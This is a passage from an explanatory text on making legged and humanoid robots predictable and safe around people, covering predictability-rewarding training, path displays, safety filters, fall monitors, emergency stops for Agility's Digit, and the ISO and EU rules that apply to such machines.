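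For a legged robot, the idea fits the path of the body better than the placement of the feet. A navigation network could turn early and clearly to show which side of a person it will pass. But the formulas need a cost that matches the observer's expectations, and most people have no clear idea of how a four-legged robot ought to recover from a slip. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, suggest learning these expectations from people instead of assuming a cost. People would demonstrate movements they consider natural, or correct and interrupt the robot when it surprises them. If p is the resulting model of what people expect, the predictability of a movement with N steps is

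(1/N) × log p(movement, given the goal and the situation)

For legged robots, corrections are more practical than demonstrations, since a person can't easily demonstrate a trot. An average over many runs can hide the event that matters most. Pagliarani and colleagues, who propose a framework but report no new experiments, warn that a single unexplained lunge may outweigh many normal runs. They also point out that a robot can make its goal obvious and still move unpredictably when it replans or recovers its balance.

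### Rewarding predictability during training

Ordinary training does not reward a robot for being predictable, and some algorithms reward random actions to encourage exploration. In *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* (2023), Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues added predictability to the training objective.

They measure unpredictability by the entropy rate, which is the average uncertainty about the next state when the earlier states are known. If a robot turns left or right at a junction with equal probability, the turn has an entropy of 1 bit. If it turns left 90% of the time, the entropy is 0.47 bits, and if it always turns left, it is zero. Training then maximises

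E[G] − k × entropy rate

where G is the usual return and k sets how much predictability counts.

Computing the entropy exactly would require the true probability of every next state. The researchers instead train a second network to predict the next state from the current state and action, and use the logarithm of its squared error to estimate the entropy. Actions that lead to well-predicted states score higher. In one version, PPO receives this score along with the ordinary reward.

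They tried the method on Walker, the flat two-legged figure that Young and Pugeault also used, and on Ant, a simulated four-legged one. Over ten runs of each policy, the figures trained for predictability kept to a much smaller range of heights and angles than those trained with ordinary PPO. The simulator's physics follows fixed rules, so in principle each action has only one possible outcome. In these tests, the penalty therefore mainly measured how hard the motion was for the second network to learn, which may be closer to what an observer cares about.

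On a simulated motorway, cars with k at 0.5 drove 10% more slowly than with ordinary PPO and stopped overtaking. Their reward per time step fell by about 8%, calculated from the published averages, but their total reward rose from 18.9 to 21.0 because they stayed on the road longer before a run ended. The second network's typical prediction error fell by roughly a quarter.

At a roundabout, the same objective led the cars to do the opposite and drive through at a constant high speed. The roundabout was the hardest part of the route to predict, and driving fast got them out of it sooner. A pedestrian waiting to cross would probably prefer a slower car, even if its exact speed were harder to predict.

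In all these tests, the predictor was a network that had the full state of the simulation and had to predict only one step ahead. A bystander sees the robot from outside and has to look further ahead, so a robot could score well and still surprise people, for example with a strange gait that it repeats exactly. The method also has no term for what people expect, which is central to Dragan and colleagues' definition.

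Jarne Ornia and colleagues' theory assumes that the policy observes the whole state, which is a further difficulty for real legged robots. They leave the partially observed case for future work. A robot that can't measure the floor's grip has to vary its steps to stay upright, and a strong penalty on variation could discourage this. With k set high enough, the best policy might be to stand still, which is easy to predict but doesn't accomplish the robot's task.

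### Displays of paths and footsteps

A robot could also project its route onto the floor or show its next footsteps on a tablet. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend such cues when the motion alone is ambiguous, if they appear early enough for people to respond. They add that cues should not replace understandable movement. How much people can trust a display depends on where the software gets the path.

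With model predictive control, the display can show the controller's own plan, but a plan as short as Nadia's, which covers 0.2 seconds, would give a bystander hardly any warning. Planned footsteps shown on the floor could also shift suddenly after a push, as the controller replans.

If a planner sends speed commands to a separate walking policy, a line projected on the floor shows only the route the planner has commanded. The walking policy may not follow that route, as happened near the pits in *LEAP* and with the Go2 that had a spring tied to its leg. A projected line would not have shown the robot's actual path in either case.

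Future footsteps are harder to display because a reactive policy doesn't store them. Software could copy the policy and its memory into a simulator and simulate the next second or two. The simulation might predict the body's path well on a familiar floor, but if a foot lands 10 milliseconds early, the later footprints could be wrong. Alternatively, a planner could choose the footholds, and developers could reward the policy for stepping on them. The display would then show the robot's actual targets, although the robot might abandon them when it stumbles.

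Developers can check any of these displays against recorded walks. Suppose that in 95 of 100 walks the robot was within 15 centimetres of the projected line two seconds after the line appeared. A band 30 centimetres wide would then represent the robot's likely position better than a thin line, and would show people how much room to leave. The developers would have to measure the error again for a new floor, a heavier load or a retrained policy. They should also report the error just after a slip or a push separately, because averaging it with the error from ordinary walking would hide it.

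Even an accurate display may not help if people misread it or don't look at it. To test whether it helps, researchers would have to stop the robot partway through a walk and ask people where it will go next, with and without the display. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend measuring how accurately people anticipate the robot and how often they intervene, alongside questionnaires about how predictable it seems. Solomon and colleagues' results are a good reason not to rely on questionnaires alone.

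## Safeguards during operation and what safety rules require

A person walking past a robot does not need to predict its footsteps if the robot reliably keeps its distance. Engineers can enforce such limits during operation, without having to change the neural network, by using separate software that corrects the learned controller's commands, monitors for signs of trouble or makes the robot sit down. These safeguards depend on sensors, a simpler model of the robot, and a safe action the robot can take when it nears a limit. Such an action is harder to provide for a two-legged robot than for one on a fixed base.

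### Correcting a command before the robot carries it out

A safety filter receives the robot's estimated state x and the action the policy proposes. If that action would take the robot out of a safe set S, the filter replaces it with the nearest action that would not:

choose u to minimise |u − π(o)|² subject to f(x, u) in S

Engineers often use a barrier function to define a set of safe states, S, so that from every state in S at least one action keeps the robot in S. A robot standing still a metre from a person is safe, for example, but one approaching at 3 metres a second from the same distance may not be, because it might be unable to stop in time.

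Suppose a robot takes 0.2 seconds to react, then brakes at 2 metres per second squared, and must stop at least half a metre from a person who is standing still. At speed v it needs 0.2v + v²/4 metres to stop. If the navigation network keeps asking for 1.5 metres a second, the filter allows these speeds:

| Distance to the person | Speed the filter allows |
|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 1.50 m/s |
| 1.2 m | 1.32 m/s |
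| 0.7 m | 0.58 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 |

Dust in front of the sensor could make this filter slow the robot unnecessarily, but overestimating the distance is worse. If the sensor reads 30 centimetres too long, a robot that is really 0.9 metres away gets the speed limit for 1.2 metres, and a full stop from that speed leaves a gap of 20 centimetres instead of 50. On a slippery floor that halves the braking, a full stop from 1.2 metres away leaves about 6 centimetres.

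The simplest filters already run on real legged robots. Bjelonic and colleagues, for example, used a few lines of code to keep ANYmal's joints off their hard stops. Filters that protect people or avoid obstacles mostly act on the walking command instead of the joints, as in the navigation work that Frey and colleagues review, because the physics is simpler there. Such a filter works only if the walking policy follows the slower command, and the *LEAP* robot did not always carry out its commands near pits.

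A filter for a temporal logic formula is usually called a shield. One way to build a shield is reactive synthesis, which Manganaris and colleagues describe as using a formula to generate a program that keeps responding correctly to new inputs. Shields and other filters can fail. The shielded robot with moving charging stations still missed some deadlines in simulation, and more than half of the simulated runs with Nath and colleagues' learned barrier function were unsafe. A filter with a faulty safe set can pass dangerous actions without any sign of a problem.

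### Watching for trouble

A runtime monitor does not choose actions. It reads the robot's sensors and raises an alarm, and other software decides what to do about it. When the rule is an STL formula, the monitor can compute the robustness score as the data arrive. Take the rule that the robot must move at no more than 0.5 metres a second whenever a person is within 2 metres:

G(person < 2 → speed ≤ 0.5)

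In each cycle the score is the larger of (distance − 2) and (0.5 − speed). With a person 1.8 metres away and the robot moving at 0.45 metres a second, the score is 0.05, so the robot is narrowly obeying the rule. An alarm set to go off below 0.1 would warn the engineer at this point, before any violation, but it would also go off many times when the robot would have stayed within the limit anyway.

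The arithmetic in a safety check is exact, so mistakes come from the sensors, the alarm level and the choice of rule. A narrow rule can miss many dangers. The wheeled robot tested by He and colleagues passed its one-step safety check almost everywhere and still had collisions.

A fall predictor needs a rule about balance. A common one treats the robot as a weight on a light leg and computes where a foot would have to land for the robot to come to rest:

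landing point = x + v/√(g/h)

Here x is how far the body is ahead of the standing foot, v is its speed, h is its height and g is 9.81. Suppose h is 1 metre, x is 5 centimetres and the robot's longest step is 60 centimetres. If a push leaves the body moving at 1.2 metres a second, the landing point is 43 centimetres away, which the robot can reach. At 2 metres a second it is 69 centimetres away, and the monitor predicts a fall.

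This would be a false alarm if the robot could recover in two steps or by swinging its arms. The monitor would miss the fall if the speed estimate were 0.3 metres a second too low, because the landing point would seem to be 59 centimetres away. It would also miss a fall caused by oil where the next foot lands, since the formula has no term for grip.

Falls are rare compared with the number of checks, so even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose it checks once a second, catches 95% of falls and wrongly raises the alarm in one check out of 1,000. A robot that falls once every 100 hours then has about 360 false alarms for each real fall. If every alarm makes the robot sit down, it sits down unnecessarily about 3.6 times an hour. Raising the alarm threshold reduces these interruptions, but the monitor then misses more falls.

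Some faults are easier to detect than an approaching fall. Zhong and colleagues' fault estimator identified a failing leg joint almost immediately in simulation. The controller then changed the robot's gait and kept it working, whereas a simpler monitor would have stopped it.

### The emergency stop

A fallback behaviour is what the robot does once a monitor or a person ends normal operation. For a factory arm, cutting the power is enough, because brakes then clamp the joints and hold the arm in place. But a balancing robot uses its motors to stay upright, so cutting the power makes it fall.

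The fall itself can injure someone. The Turkish newspaper article *İnsan yaklaşınca irkilen robot tanıtıldı* (Türkiye Gazetesi) reports that Agility Robotics' Digit 5, a humanoid announced in September 2026, weighs 129 kilograms and is about 1.81 metres tall. If its centre of mass dropped by 80 centimetres, the fall would release about 1,000 joules, roughly the energy of a 25-kilogram bag of cement dropped from 4 metres.

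Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company's third-generation Digit at first had only a remote emergency stop. Engineers then added a safety controller outside the robot, but this created a new hazard because the robot fell whenever the two lost contact. The company later put a safety controller inside the robot, a separate industrial computer that can step in if the main software has a bug or makes a bad decision.

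Agility Robotics added a category 1 stop to its humanoid robot Digit, which cuts power to the motors only after the machine has slowed down, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. The power stays on until Digit can stop without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

Stopping a robot with the power on works only if something can still balance it during the stop. If the balancing software is itself at fault, keeping the power on gives a flailing robot more time to hit someone, but cutting the power makes the robot fall at once. A sensible design sets a time limit, after which the safety controller cuts the power whatever the robot's posture. No single limit is best both for faults in the balancing software and for faults that leave it working. People stopped the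 violently moving Unitree H1 by cutting its power.

Automation World reports that Digit's safety controller meets performance level d, a reliability grade for safety circuits. This grade usually allows between one dangerous failure in ten million hours and one in a million. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), Agility's robots have worked more than 65,000 hours, which is too few to confirm a rate that low. Even if the circuit had never failed in that time, the 3/T rule would only support a rate below one failure in about 22,000 hours. Engineers therefore calculate the grade from the reliability of the parts and the way the circuit checks itself. That calculation does not cover whether the cameras will recognise a person kneeling behind a pallet.

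### Sitting down when someone comes near

Wheeled warehouse robots protect people by monitoring the distance to them and stopping when someone comes too close. In Tech Briefs, Agility's Melonee Wise says this is harder for a humanoid because the robot has to keep balancing and its work involves touching things instead of avoiding them. Unlike a wheeled robot, a humanoid that stops while standing can still fall on someone.

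Sitting or kneeling removes most of that danger. Digit 5 watches for people and responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position", according to the company's announcement, quoted in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026). A promotional video shows it dropping to its knees as a person comes round a corner. Türkiye Gazetesi reports that the robot first slows down and, if the person keeps coming, stops, sits or switches off its motors. Claims Journal reports that lights and sounds warn people when it is about to move.

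Earlier versions of Agility Robotics' Digit robot had to work behind physical barriers. The company uses the term "cooperative safety" for a robot that shares a space with people at a safe distance without barriers. That distance depends on how quickly the robot can sit down. If a person walks towards it at 1.6 metres a second, the software needs 0.3 seconds to recognise them, and sitting takes 2 seconds, the person covers 3.7 metres before the robot is seated. If the robot could still fall and reach as far as its full height until then, it would have to react when the person was 5.5 metres away. It may not see a person that early around a blind corner.

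A bystander can anticipate a robot sitting down far more easily than a recovery step, because sitting looks much the same whatever gait the network has learned. The graded response loses some of this predictability, since a person may not know whether the robot will step aside, freeze or sit. A robot that sits down after a false alarm can also block an aisle, and someone carrying a box may trip over it. On a staircase, the robot may have nowhere to sit.

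The evidence on Digit 5 so far comes mostly from its maker, Agility. Türkiye Gazetesi reports that early access will begin in the first half of 2027 and general sales near the end of that year. Earlier models worked behind barriers, so their operating hours are little evidence of how often Digit 5 will fail to detect a person. Koetsier (2026) warns in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* that a polished demonstration shows a robot in ideal conditions, not in the rare, confusing ones that matter most for safety. Agility says that makers should measure how their detection models perform, identify why they fail and keep checking them after delivery.

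### What the technical standards cover

Standards are voluntary, but customers and regulators often ask for them. The main one for factory robots is ISO 10218. According to ISO (2025), Part 1 covers safe design, measures to reduce risk and the information a maker must give users. It treats the robot as an incomplete machine, because the hazards also depend on the tool the robot holds and where it works. Part 1 excludes consumer products and service robots that the public can approach.

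Humanoids do not fit neatly into either the industrial or the service robot category. A draft standard, ISO 25785-1, therefore covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced, however many legs or wheels they have. ISO listed it in June 2026 as a committee draft under consultation, so its requirements can still change and no maker can yet claim to meet the finished standard. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, from February 2026, reports that Carole Franklin, who directs standards work at the US automation trade association A3, expected publication around May 2028. She said the danger of a robot falling when it loses power was one of the new problems the standard has to address.

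The draft standard leaves out many of the robots in this field. It applies only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not cover the kicking robots at the museum in Xiangyang and the show in Urumqi. It also would not cover any robot whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's remote control. Four-legged robots already inspect mines, nuclear sites and gas platforms, but the draft does not address the hazards of working underground, in nuclear environments or in potentially explosive ones. A planned second part will cover fitting the robot into a particular application.

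### European law and "self-evolving" machines

According to the law firm Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), the binding EU Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces the Machinery Directive without a transition period. The Regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machines with built-in systems of this kind that perform safety functions. Makers must also design self-evolving machinery to stay within defined limits however its behaviour develops.

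This wording may or may not include a network with frozen weights. "Self-evolving" ordinarily describes a machine that changes itself after sale, which a frozen network does not do. Gowling WLG supports this reading when it describes a system that "adapts and learns" during operation. But in the same article, it concludes that any machinery using machine learning for safety functions will need outside certification, which would include frozen networks.

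The word "behaviour" is also hard to interpret. The policy of Liu and colleagues has fixed weights, yet its memory of a fall changed how the robot balanced in later trials. A regulator could call that self-evolving, but this reading is so broad that it would cover almost any controller with a memory, including a simple one that learns a sensor's offset.

The table applies the wording to three cases, on the assumption that "self-evolving" has its ordinary sense.

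| Component | Performs a safety function? | Outside assessment under this category? |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen walking policy with independent safety circuits | Probably not | Probably not |
| Frozen network that detects people and triggers a stop | Yes | No, but yes on Gowling's broader reading |
| Detection network that keeps learning on site | Yes | Yes |

A frozen walking policy most likely falls outside the category, though the case is weaker for a balancing robot than for a wheeled one. If the policy has to keep the robot upright while it sits down in an emergency, the policy arguably performs a safety function. A maker can avoid the question by giving that job to a separate controller. A machine outside the category must still meet the Regulation's general safety requirements.

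The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the EU's AI Act by moving machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's first annex. The French occupational-safety body EUROGIP explains that the Act's technical duties for high-risk AI no longer apply directly to machinery, and that a maker should not need a separate assessment under the Act. The stated aim is to avoid overlapping rules.

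*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, an opinion article in Social Europe, objects that the change leaves machinery with no equivalent to the AI Act's duties on matters such as data governance and quality management until the European Commission writes AI-specific safeguards into the Machinery Regulation. The Commission has until August 2028 to do so. The article gives the example of a forklift whose AI braking fails to recognise a worker, with no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the network was at fault.

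The objection is stronger for frozen networks, because the Machinery Regulation's rules on machine learning are written for self-evolving systems and may not cover a frozen detector. Makers still cannot ignore the risk. In a commentary from May, before the amendment was adopted, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) wrote that during the transition makers could rely on standards developed for the AI Act. Where no harmonised standard exists, they must base their risk assessment on current technical standards and take the state of science into account.

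Agility plans to expand in Europe early in 2027, according to Claims Journal, just as the Regulation starts to apply. The standard for balancing robots is due more than a year later, and the AI safeguards may come later still. Until then, makers of legged robots have to work out much of their own case for why a robot that can fall is safe enough.

### Limits on behaviour and finished tasks

Limits on speed, force and distance are easier to understand and check than predictions of the robot's movements. A site manager can understand "no faster than half a metre a second near people" without knowing anything about the network, and a tester can check it with a stopwatch. The limit also stays the same when the maker retrains the policy, although someone has to test again that the robot keeps to it.

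Some of these limits are hard to apply to legs. Frey and colleagues explain that in many modern legged robots, joint torque is roughly proportional to motor current, so software can limit an arm's torque without extra sensors. But a running four-legged robot can push on the ground with up to three times its weight, and a force limit low enough to protect a person's foot would stop it from running. Speed limits can also prevent a robot from catching itself. If the robot in the fall-prediction example has to place a foot 43 centimetres away within 0.3 seconds, the foot must average at least 1.4 metres a second, so a limit of 1 metre a second would cause the fall. Near people, engineers can more safely limit the speed of the robot's whole body than the speed of a leg moving to prevent a fall.

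The main objection is that none of this shows the robot will do its job. A robot that never leaves its charger respects every limit on speed, force and distance. Manganaris and colleagues use an office robot to distinguish safety requirements from requirements to complete a task. "Never enter the conference room while it is busy" is a safety requirement, and a monitor can report a violation as soon as it happens. "Visit the break room at least once" is what logicians call a guarantee. Without a deadline, a monitor can never report that the robot has failed, because the robot might still go there later.

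Safeguards can also make a robot less likely to finish its task. If 40 people an hour pass a robot and it sits for 45 seconds each time, it could lose up to half its working time. Zhong and colleagues' damaged Go2 limited its tilt to protect its balance, and it stayed upright more often than it placed its object.

For a robot that moves bins, this is usually a good trade, since a late bin harms nobody. It is a worse trade when stopping is dangerous, such as when a robot is carrying urgent medicine or sits down in a fire exit. In such cases, the customer needs evidence about the limits and a separate success rate for the task. The maker should measure that rate with the safeguards switched on and people walking past, because a trial in an empty corridor would miss the interruptions they cause.
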